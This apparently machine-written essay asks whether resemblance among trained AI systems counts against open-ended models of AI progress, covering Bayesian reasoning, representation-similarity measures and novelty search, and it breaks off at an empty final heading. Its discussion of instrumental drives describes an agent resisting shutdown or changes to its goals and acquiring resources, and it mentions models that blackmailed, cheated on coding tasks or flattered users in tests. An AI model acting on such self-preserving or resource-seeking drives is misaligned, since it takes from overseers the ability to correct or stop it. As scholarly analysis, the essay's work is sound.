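# Convergence among trained AI systems as evidence against open-ended models of AI

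## Optimisation framings, open-ended framings and the question of convergence

Neural networks built by separate organisations often resemble one another. They may encode the same inputs in similar ways, give similar answers to questions with no single right answer, make the same mistakes and show some of the same goal-related behaviour. Convergence means that this resemblance grows as systems become more capable or train for longer, whereas similarity is resemblance at one moment.

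These findings bear on a dispute about how to forecast advanced AI. An optimisation framing treats AI systems, or the process that produces them, as searching for the best means to some objective, so a forecaster who knows the objective can partly predict where the search will end. An open-ended framing treats AI as a process that keeps producing new forms and goals without settling on an end point, so today's systems are a poor guide to later ones. Convergence seems to support the optimisation framing. The main rival explanation is a common cause, such as shared data, architectures, training methods or a shared teacher model, which would make the systems alike whatever the task demanded.

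### Training and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over many batches of data.

Large language models are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents, and the loss is high when it gives a low probability to the fragment that came next. In preference tuning, people or other models compare candidate answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high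 scores more likely. All three stages reward outputs but leave open how the network produces them.

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network handles in similar ways tend to receive similar lists, so the representation of a sentence about a dog is usually closer to that of a sentence about a puppy than to that of one about a tax return. Two networks can use different numbers, and even lists of different lengths, and still arrange the same inputs in the same pattern.

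### Three versions of the optimisation framing

In the training version, the task and the loss limit which functions a network can end up computing. Most possible functions would predict text badly, so training rules them out, and fewer remain as the demands rise. If the remaining solutions resemble one another, then separately trained networks should too, and better networks should do so more. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws a parallel with convergent evolution, in which eyes arose independently in many lineages, and points to the apparently comparable internal geometries of models with different architectures, training regimes and kinds of input. The argument is weakest in assuming that the remaining solutions are alike, since two networks can reach the same loss through different internal computations. Even where their computations match, the reason may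 be a bias of gradient descent or a shared dataset and have little to do with the task.

The agent version is about what capable goal-seeking systems do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a chess robot whose utility function (the rule by which it ranks outcomes) rewards only winning games against good players, not survival or wealth. If the robot maximises expected utility, it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and money, which would help it win, and to resist a change to its utility function that made it play draughts as well, because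 it would then play less chess.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual form and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. A tendency to seek such things because they help with many different goals is called an instrumental drive. Later work on power-seeking proved part of this argument as a theorem.

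Two features of Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence matter for any argument from convergence. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so final goals may vary without limit even among agents that share intermediate aims. Bostrom also stressed that shared intermediate aims do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since a very capable agent might pursue resources in a way nobody had thought of. An observer who found the same drives in every advanced system would still not know the systems' final goals or what they would do next.

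The agent version also assumes that the system is a goal-maximiser. Omohundro expected this because a system able to redesign itself will treat its own irrationalities as opportunities for improvement, which makes rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving ones. Bostrom was more cautious. He accepted that a bookmaker can arrange bets that an agent with incoherent beliefs is certain to lose overall, but argued that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker gains little from removing every incoherence and may save effort by leaving some in place. Experiments therefore have to determine how closely trained systems approach the ideal agent of these arguments.

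The development version concerns the technology as a whole rather than individual systems. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, defended a strong form of it in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies humanity develops and in what order. On their view, agents that fully replace human workers will arrive because they are much more useful than tools that only assist, and the only real choice is whether to hasten them. Drago rejected this determinism in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can advance some technologies ahead of others.

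One of the three versions can be true while another is false, so evidence for one supports the others only with a further argument. For example, companies could all end up building autonomous workers whose internal workings differ greatly. They could also use networks with nearly identical representations in very different products.

### The open-ended framing

The open-ended framing grew out of artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living systems in software. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast ordinary machine-learning runs, which stop after solving their problem or failing to, with evolution on Earth, which has run for billions of years and still produces new kinds of organism. They explain this partly by the fact that solutions create new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and they made possible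 a quite different one, the giraffe. Such a process enlarges the space it searches, which makes it harder to program than a search through a fixed space.

Behind this lies a criticism of objectives. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that rewarding progress towards an ambitious goal often discards the stepping stones that lead there, because the stepping stones need not resemble the goal. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, in which pulling the fingers apart tightens the grip and the way out begins with pushing them together. They proposed an alternative, novelty search, which rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from its predecessors. The algorithm keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores each newcomer x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

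ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. Candidates in sparsely visited regions score highest and reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. In some runs they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, and in others for finishing where no robot had finished before, which is called novelty search. In a hard maze, with dead ends that lead close to the exit, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40, about as often as selecting robots at random (4 of 40). The advantage of novelty search depended on the walls limiting where robots could finish. When the experimenters opened the outer boundary, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and search for the exit in 2, which was not a statistically significant difference.

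The maze experiment also complicates the training version of the optimisation framing. Under the exit-seeking objective, the robots' final positions clustered around the dead ends. Searches with the same objective can therefore produce similar results because they get stuck in the same places, even when a better and quite different solution exists elsewhere.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

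- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who has seen the history only up to a given point will always encounter harder-to-predict artifacts later on. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts a given later artifact better.

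A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition because every frame comes from the same distribution. The viewer's predictions improve for a while as they learn how often each shade appears, but a frame a year away is no harder to predict than the next one. A television that someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary, unrelated distributions can satisfy novelty, but it fails the learnability condition. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next, so a longer history doesn't help the viewer predict it.

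Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the period of time. Hughes and colleagues counted AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, as open-ended for human experts, who found its successive strategies surprising and could learn from them. An oracle who already knew perfect play would never find the strategies novel. They also discussed AdA, an agent trained on a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, which was open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off.

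They judged the foundation models of 2024 (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) not to be open-ended, because an observer who can model a fixed training set will eventually stop being surprised. They acknowledged that periodically retraining a model on new data, or giving it new material in context, weakens this argument. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have persistent memory or modify themselves in between. They add that forecasters have grounds to expect high-reward behaviour from a system with a fixed reward, but no similar basis for predicting what a fully open-ended system will do.

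Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, objected to novelty and learnability as the test of open-endedness because an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. Their definition is based on how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in such a way that this required information grows in proportion to time. A choice among a fixed, finite number of actions does not qualify, because a bounded amount of information is enough to identify the best one. Zhu and Van Roy constructed an environment that does qualify, in which the agent can include or leave out each of an endless list of features. Features are harmful on average, but some are beneficial, so there is always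 another good one to discover. A variant in which each reward is either 0 or 1 also qualifies.

### From resemblance to a verdict

The disputed inference is that open-ended framings are wrong because trained systems resemble one another. It has three steps. First, the resemblance shows that the task determines the form of the solution. Second, the task will constrain more capable systems at least as strongly. Third, AI is therefore heading for a limited set of forms, which leaves no room for endless novelty.

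A common cause would weaken the first step, and a change in how developers build AI could weaken the extrapolation. The last step is also doubtful because the optimisation and open-ended framings are less mutually exclusive than it requires. Evolution is the standard example of an open-ended process, yet it produced eyes many times. AlphaGo pursued one fixed objective, winning at Go, and still met Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness for human observers. In Zhu and Van Roy's environments, the agent maximises reward and never runs out of useful things to learn. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a position that combines the two framings, in which intelligence is a kind of search and a suitable open-ended search steadily improves general performance.

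*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) distinguishes improvement within a fixed language, such as better prediction or compression, from the construction of a new language that can express distinctions the old one could not. Networks might converge closely on the best way to improve within a fixed language while the construction of new languages remained open-ended. The paper also notes that every physical system is finite, so an unending supply of novelty would have to come from outside any individual system, for instance from its exchanges with others. Comparing models in pairs could miss this novelty entirely.

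So the inference fails as a deduction, but it may still hold probabilistically if the resemblance researchers observe is much more likely under an optimisation framing than under an open-ended one. Three kinds of evidence are relevant. Studies of representations test whether networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, which bears most directly on the training version. Studies of behaviour compare models' answers to open questions and the mistakes they share, though copying and common data are especially serious alternative explanations for these similarities. Studies of drives test the agent version by looking for shared preferences, resistance to shutdown, resource-seeking and consistent pursuit of reward. All three can support the development version only indirectly, because that version concerns what people will choose to build.

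## Deciding what each framing predicts before looking at the evidence

Judging a convergence finding starts with estimating how probable the result would be if the optimisation framing were true, and how probable it would be if the open-ended framing were true. People who already know the result can easily bias both estimates towards the framing they favour, so it is best to write the estimates down before the study's results come out.

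Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself that a prediction came before the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism, the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it afterwards. Douglas and Magnus's survey, *State of the field*, found considerable disagreement about how much successful prediction is worth. Early predictions are useful in practice either way, because neither framing comes with a formula that fixes its probabilities, and this leaves a lot of room to adjust them after seeing the evidence.

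### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write Opt for the optimisation framing, Open for the open-ended framing and E for the finding. The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule then says:

P(Opt | E) / P(Open | E) = [P(E | Opt) / P(E | Open)] × [P(Opt) / P(Open)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more plausible one framing was than the other before the finding. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the finding is under one framing than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence enters the calculation only through this ratio. Even a striking finding leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable under both framings.

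A large likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis improbable, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Among Americans alive at the start of 2000, about 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen person was that old multiplies by about ten the odds that the person died, but the probability rises only from 0.9% to 8% because few people died that year.

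The numbers in the next table are illustrative. One imagined study compares models trained on largely the same web text, and the other compares models with no training data in common.

| Study | P(alike given Opt) | P(alike given Open) | Ratio if alike | Ratio if not alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| No shared data | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Someone who gives the optimisation framing a 50% chance should raise that only to about 53% on learning that the models with shared data are alike. If models without shared data were alike, the same person should move to 78%, and a sceptic who started at 20% should move to 47%.

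The last column matters as well, because if resemblance would support a framing, its absence has to count against that framing. In the shared-data study, finding no resemblance would halve the odds on the optimisation framing, a bigger change than finding resemblance could make. Studies of models with similar training can therefore provide stronger evidence against the optimisation framing than for it.

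### How a common cause weakens the evidence

A common cause is not a third framing, since a defender of either one can accept that models share data. It enters the calculation as an auxiliary hypothesis, a background claim that connects a theory to what observers should see. Let c be the probability that shared data would make the models alike by itself. If it would not, suppose that the probabilities are those of the study without shared data. Then:

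P(E | Opt) = c + (1 − c) × 0.7

P(E | Open) = c + (1 − c) × 0.2

When c is 0, the ratio is 3.5. When c is 0.75, the two probabilities become 0.925 and 0.8, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. When c is 0.95, the ratio is barely above 1. Two people who agree about what each framing implies can therefore still disagree about a convergence finding if they disagree about c. Experiments that vary the data, architecture or teacher model can narrow that disagreement.

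Biologists face the reverse problem. They want to know whether two species share an ancestor, and the rival explanation is that similar environments shaped them separately. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, calculated the likelihood ratio of common to separate ancestry when two species share a trait. In their simplest model it is

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt)

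where p is the probability that a species has the trait, t is the time since the supposed ancestor and r is the rate at which traits change. For a very recent ancestor this is close to 1/p. A trait that half of all species have gives a ratio of 2, while a trait that one in a hundred has gives 100.

Darwin held that adaptive similarities are "almost valueless" as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish, for example, both have streamlined bodies because both swim. Sober and Steel found that Darwin was right when selection pushes each lineage towards the trait, and that harmful shared traits are then the best evidence of ancestry. By analogy, we learn little about whether two models share a source when both answer a question correctly, and more when both repeat the same strange falsehood.

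But Darwin overgeneralised. The genetic code is useful to every organism and nearly universal, yet it is strong evidence of common ancestry. Sober and Steel suggest this is because selection preserved the code once lineages had it. A feature of AI systems could have a similar history if developers inherited a workable design and kept it because changing it would break other things. So a shared feature's usefulness does not show that the task produced it independently in each system.

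### Why findings from the same models do not multiply

Likelihood ratios from several findings can be multiplied only if the findings are independent given each hypothesis. Suppose three studies examine the same twenty models and find similar representations, similar answers to open questions and shared mistakes. If each finding has probability 0.7 under the optimisation framing and 0.2 under the open-ended one, multiplying the three ratios gives 3.5³, or about 43.

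That calculation treats the three results as separate coincidences under the open-ended framing, with a joint probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. Suppose instead that 0.2 is the chance that the models share an unnoticed source, such as text that an earlier model wrote, and that this source would make them alike in all three respects. The joint probability under the open-ended framing is then 0.2. Under the optimisation framing, it is between 0.34, if the findings are independent, and 0.7, if they always occur together. The combined ratio is therefore between 1.7 and 3.5, so the second and third studies add no support for the optimisation framing.

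Adding more models runs into a similar limit. *The Universe of Universes* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effective number of independent models in a group of N:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about panels of language models that judge other models' answers. Extra judges cannot keep adding independent evidence while their errors are positively correlated.

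Measured correlations can be high enough to make this limit severe. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough estimates of quantities and found that errors from different models correlated at 0.591. Thirty such answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, so choosing one model from each family would probably not have helped. The paper lists similar training text, properties of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Mistakes in the answer key would make models that agreed on the right answer appear to share an error.

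*Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight families amounted to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These correlations concern errors on particular tests and may not carry over to representations or drives, but they still make the number of models a poor measure of how much evidence a study contains. The number of pairs is a worse measure, since 15 models form 105 pairs.

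Linguists have long had this difficulty with related languages. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that balanced sampling forces researchers to ignore most of their data and still doesn't make the sampled languages completely independent. Researchers can instead include the languages' family tree in the analysis, while allowing for uncertainty about its shape. For AI models, this would require knowing which datasets and which other models' outputs each was trained on, which developers often keep secret.

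### Which findings bear on which version

The supporting assumption needed to interpret a finding differs for each version of the optimisation framing. The table shows which version each kind of finding is most directly relevant to.

| Finding | Version it could support | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Alike representations | Training | The task produced the match, and a shared source did not |
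| Alike answers to open questions | Training, if pleasing raters counts as the task | Separate groups of raters would reward the same answers |
| Shared mistakes | Training, in the weak sense that searches get stuck in the same places | Common text and faulty questions do not explain the mistakes |
| Shared stated preferences | Agent | The statements predict what the systems do |
| Shared instrumental drives | Agent | The drives appear under different final goals, without direct training |

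Stated preferences are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose models from different companies all ranked the same final outcomes highest. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would not have predicted this, because it concerns only intermediate aims, and similar preference tuning would be an obvious explanation. The finding could still support the assumption that the systems have consistent preferences if their choices in one setting predicted their choices in another.

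Evidence for the training version does not automatically support the agent version, because a product of optimisation need not itself optimise anything. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on kinds of optimisation, gives the example of a bottle cap. Its designers optimised it to keep water in, but the cap runs no search and pursues no aim. The essay separates selection, which picks from a set of candidates as a filter or natural selection does, from control, which steers by feedback as a heat-seeking missile does. Gradient descent is closer to selection. If a hundred independently trained image classifiers had identical representations, that would be excellent evidence that training selects reliably, but no evidence that any of them would resist being switched off. Supporting the agent version requires a further argument that, on some tasks, training selects networks that pursue goals.

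Similar networks can go into very different products, so the development version needs another kind of evidence. It would be directly supported if companies or countries with little contact built the same kinds of system in the same order. The table contains no findings of this kind.

### How each framing can absorb contrary results

If separately trained models differ, a defender of the training version can answer that the models are not yet capable enough, that the task was too narrow, or that the measure failed to detect the similarity. Any of these may be correct. But someone who is ready to use any of them cannot also say that resemblance had a probability of 0.7, because a framing that fits both results well should spread its probability between them.

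The agent version can be made to fit any behaviour, because any sequence of actions maximises some utility function, if only one that ranks that exact sequence first. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence depends on internal preferences as well as outward behaviour, so behaviour is not coherent just because an observer can rationalise it that way. A fair test would therefore estimate a system's preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another. Omohundro's qualification that something may counteract the drives must also be applied carefully, because otherwise any missing drive could be attributed to safety training.

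*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI built with current methods will acquire preferences very unlike human ones and will kill everyone. The paper objects that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence, and none about earlier systems, is functionally unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares had offered six lines of evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. The paper answers that all six are recognisably human behaviours and fit a theory of "human drives" better. A list of cases cannot settle this without estimates of how probable each behaviour is under each theory. Cheating on a coding task is likely under both, so its likelihood ratio is near 1 and it barely favours either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's own view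 that incentives largely determine which technologies arrive would need dates to be testable, since otherwise any missing technology could simply be late.

A framing can be testable without ruling anything out completely. In Bayesian terms, strict falsification is the extreme case in which a theory gives the observed result zero probability. Repeated results that the theory makes improbable can count against it nearly as strongly. Five independent findings that each favour the rival by 3.5 to 1 would turn prior odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a framing into odds of about 26 to 1 against it.

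Defenders of the open-ended framing can also explain away contrary evidence, using the definition that Hughes and colleagues gave. Hughes and colleagues excluded models trained on fixed datasets, so resemblance among such models hardly counts against the framing. Their novelty condition requires only that something harder to predict eventually appears, which no finite record can contradict. They also distinguish infinite open-endedness from the finite kind, which lasts only up to some time horizon, so a defender can redescribe a system that levels off as finitely open-ended.

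Hughes and colleagues close one loophole by requiring that the observer's measure of prediction error be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the system's output and find novelty in artifacts of its own making. Forecasters could extend the rule by also naming the observer and the time horizon in advance.

### Novelty-seeking under both framings

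The pursuit of novelty seems at first to favour the open-ended framing. In a forum exchange, Ivan Vendrov asked whether the case for instrumental drives might be false. He argued that if Lehman and Stanley are right about novelty search, incoherent processes that pursue novelty will reliably outcompete coherent agents that keep their goals stable. A coherent agent here is one that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so an observer can describe its choices as maximising expected utility.

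One reply was that seeking novelty is compatible with coherence and is itself an instrumental drive, because learning increases an agent's expected power. The exit-seeking searches in Lehman and Stanley's work could not plan, so they could not explore for the sake of a later gain. A planning agent convinced by the argument for novelty search would use novelty search as a tool.

Vendrov argued that if incoherent search really is superior, coherent agents will not last in competition with it and are more likely to dissolve into it than to harness it. Vendrov added that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, do not obey the axioms. Another participant thought the exchange had conflated two issues. Competent entities commonly protect themselves, try to become smarter and want resources, but they may never become coherent maximisers with stable goals, because a growing mind faces a growing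 world with more and more possible projects.

The maze results do not support "reliably", since novelty search lost most of its advantage when the experimenters opened the outer wall. The reply is stronger, but it makes the agent version harder to test. Once novelty-seeking counts as an instrumental drive, both framings predict it, so observing it barely changes the odds. The framings differ on when novelty-seeking should stop. An agent with a fixed goal should stop exploring once it expects further exploration to hinder that goal more than help it, whereas a process that keeps forming new goals has no such stopping point. Experimenters could give an agent a known goal and a deadline, then check whether exploration fades as the deadline approaches.

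The same problem affects other drives. Some people who expect open-ended selection among AI systems also expect those systems to seek self-preservation and resources as ends in themselves. Finding these drives would distinguish the framings only if experimenters also checked whether each drive disappears when it stops serving the agent's goal.

### What each framing would have to forbid

For the optimisation framing, each version needs its own prohibition, or at least a result to which it gives a low probability:

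- The training version should forbid networks from growing less alike as they improve at the same task, when they share neither data nor architecture. Its defenders would have to name the task, the measure and the level of agreement to expect by chance.
- The agent version should forbid capable agents with varied goals from remaining indifferent to shutdown when they understand that it would defeat those goals and nobody has trained them to accept it.
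- The development version should forbid well-funded developers with the same incentives from continuing to build very different kinds of system after a stated date.

Hughes and colleagues made some predictions of this sort for open-endedness. They expected that AdA, an agent trained on billions of simulated tasks, would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computing power, unless its environment became richer. They also predicted in 2024 that gains from scaling up models trained only on passively collected data would soon level off, short of superhuman intelligence. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning as well, so later progress does not test that prediction cleanly.

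The definition of open-endedness describes one system over time, so neither commitment concerns resemblance between systems. If two Go programs discovered the same strategies in the same order, each would be open-ended to an observer who had watched only that program. Convergence conflicts with the open-ended framing only with the added claim that separate runs go in different directions.

Researchers could test the added claim by training a predictor on the whole history of one run and using it to predict another. The predictor's error should shrink as the runs advance if the task determines the outcome, and grow if the runs are open-ended and diverge. Without that claim, no finding of convergence can count against the open-ended framing.

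## Measuring whether models organise information alike

The training version of the optimisation framing predicts that networks will arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar patterns as they improve, even when their data and architectures differ. The lists of numbers that two networks use to represent inputs have no common format, so researchers test this by checking whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other.

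Researchers can compare models by which items each model places near each other or by how far apart it places them, and they can look at a handful of neighbours or thousands. Studies of largely the same models have reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things.

### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Suppose that two models, X and Y, have each produced representations of the same n items. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in X, written N_X(i), and its k nearest neighbours in Y, written N_Y(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

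score = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| is the number of items in both lists, and the sum runs over all n items. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models, and a score of 0 means no item shares any neighbours between the two models.

In the table, two imaginary models represent each of six items by a single number, so the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers.

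| Item | Number in X | Number in Y | Nearest in X | Nearest in Y | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | Puppy | Wolf | No |
| Puppy | 1 | 5 | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | Puppy | Dog | No |
| Car | 10 | 41 | Van | Bicycle | No |
| Van | 12 | 43 | Car | Car | Yes |
| Bicycle | 15 | 40 | Van | Car | No |

With k = 1, two of the six items match, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours in both models are the other two animals, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. Both models separate animals from vehicles but arrange the members of each group differently, and only the score with k = 1 shows this difference. Distances do not affect the score, so it makes no difference that the gap between the two groups is 7 in X and 35 in Y.

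Interpreting a score also requires a null model, which gives the score expected if Y's arrangement were unrelated to X's. Each of the other n − 1 items would then be equally likely to appear in a given list, so the expected score would be k/(n − 1). In the example, this is 0.2 for k = 1, so a score of 0.33 is only weak evidence that the arrangements are related.

Comparing an image model with a language model requires matched pairs, in which item i is a photograph for the image model and the photograph's caption for the language model.

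### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the relationships at once. For each model, the researcher builds a table of similarity values for every pair of items. The most common version, linear CKA, calculates each value by multiplying the two items' lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The researcher then centres each table by subtracting averages and calculates how closely the two tables match, much as a correlation coefficient compares two columns of figures. A score of 1 means that the centred tables are proportional to each other. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all its numbers by the same constant, does not change the score.

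CKA is a global measure because it counts every pair of items, including pairs with nothing in common. The nearest-neighbour score is local because it uses only each item's closest neighbours. It depends on which items are closest but not on how similar they are, whereas CKA also depends on the sizes of the similarities. These two differences later became a point of dispute.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

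*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

One experiment grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could do well. Models in the more capable groups were more similar to one another. But 17 of the models were vision transformers and 61 were convolutional networks, many of which had been trained on synthetic images. If the transformers were also the most capable, as seems likely, their shared architecture could explain part of the pattern.

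In the better-known experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models' representations of 1,024 Wikipedia images with language models' representations of the images' captions, using k = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted web text better had higher scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that more closely resembled the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

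Most of these vision models had learned without any text, which makes the result more interesting than a similarity between two language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, scored higher, as we would expect if the similarity had a common cause. The highest scores were only 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

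They offered three explanations for convergence:

- Task generality: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Capacity: if a best representation exists, larger models can come closer to it, whereas small models may settle on different approximations.
- Simplicity bias: deep networks tend to find simple solutions that fit their data, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

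All three are forms of the training version of the optimisation framing, but the explanation from simplicity bias depends partly on the networks and how they learn, so a different kind of learner could reach a different solution to the same task.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for a common end point. They imagined a world made of separate events, each of which produces observations such as an image or a sentence. A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For an ideal learner of this kind, the similarity between the representations of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

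log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and each of these belongs to only that event, the probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. An ideal image learner and an ideal text learner would therefore end up with the same similarities. As a small check, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs. The layout roughly matched the one they obtained from language models' representations of colour words.

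Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and found that more detailed captions raised the scores. They also acknowledged that researchers' shared preferences and available hardware could push models towards similar forms.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object to inferring from the similarity between models that they represent reality. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental content. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, so its correlation with dogs does not settle what it represents. Similarity between models does not settle what they represent either, and is compatible with the weaker claim that models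 trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The training version needs only this weaker claim, provided that the task and not a shared source produced the structures.

Huh and colleagues chose their similarity measure after trying another, so their finding deserves a lower likelihood ratio than if they had fixed the method in advance. Trying several measures makes a trend easier to find, even if the open-ended framing is right. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then chose the nearest-neighbour score, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also reported that a simpler way of extracting the language models' representations gave no strong signal. These choices are reasonable, and the paper discloses them.

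### Translation without matched examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used a different test on embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single representation for uses such as search. If two such models arrange passages in the same pattern, researchers should be able to translate one model's representations into the other's format from the pattern alone, without knowing which representations belong to the same passage.

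Their system, vec2vec, converts both models' representations into a common intermediate format and then into either model's own format. During training it receives representations of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other. Four pressures shape the translation:

- Other networks try to distinguish translated representations from real ones, and the translator learns to defeat them.
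- A representation converted to the common format and back should return to where it started.
- So should a representation translated into the other model's format and back again.
- Passages that were close together before translation should remain close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues then translated the representations of new passages and checked whether each result lay closest to the target model's own representation of the same passage, out of 8,192 candidates. For models built on different base networks, this succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 0% without translation. The highest average cosine similarity between translated and true representations was 0.92 (1 means that they point in the same direction), for two models both built on BERT. Pairs with the same base network matched almost perfectly even without translation, so they are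 weak evidence that independently developed models are alike.

Finding one passage among 8,192 is a demanding test of detailed structure, but vec2vec performed worse on kinds of text it had not trained on. On medical records, it succeeded between 1% and 60% of the time for models with different base networks. Translation between text models and CLIP succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. These failures may reflect the translator's limits more than differences between the models, and Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

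The successes support the "strong" form of the hypothesis, which covers only networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. They do not show that image and text models share detailed structure. The text models may also be similar because they learned from overlapping text, which this test does not rule out.

### Calibrating scores against chance

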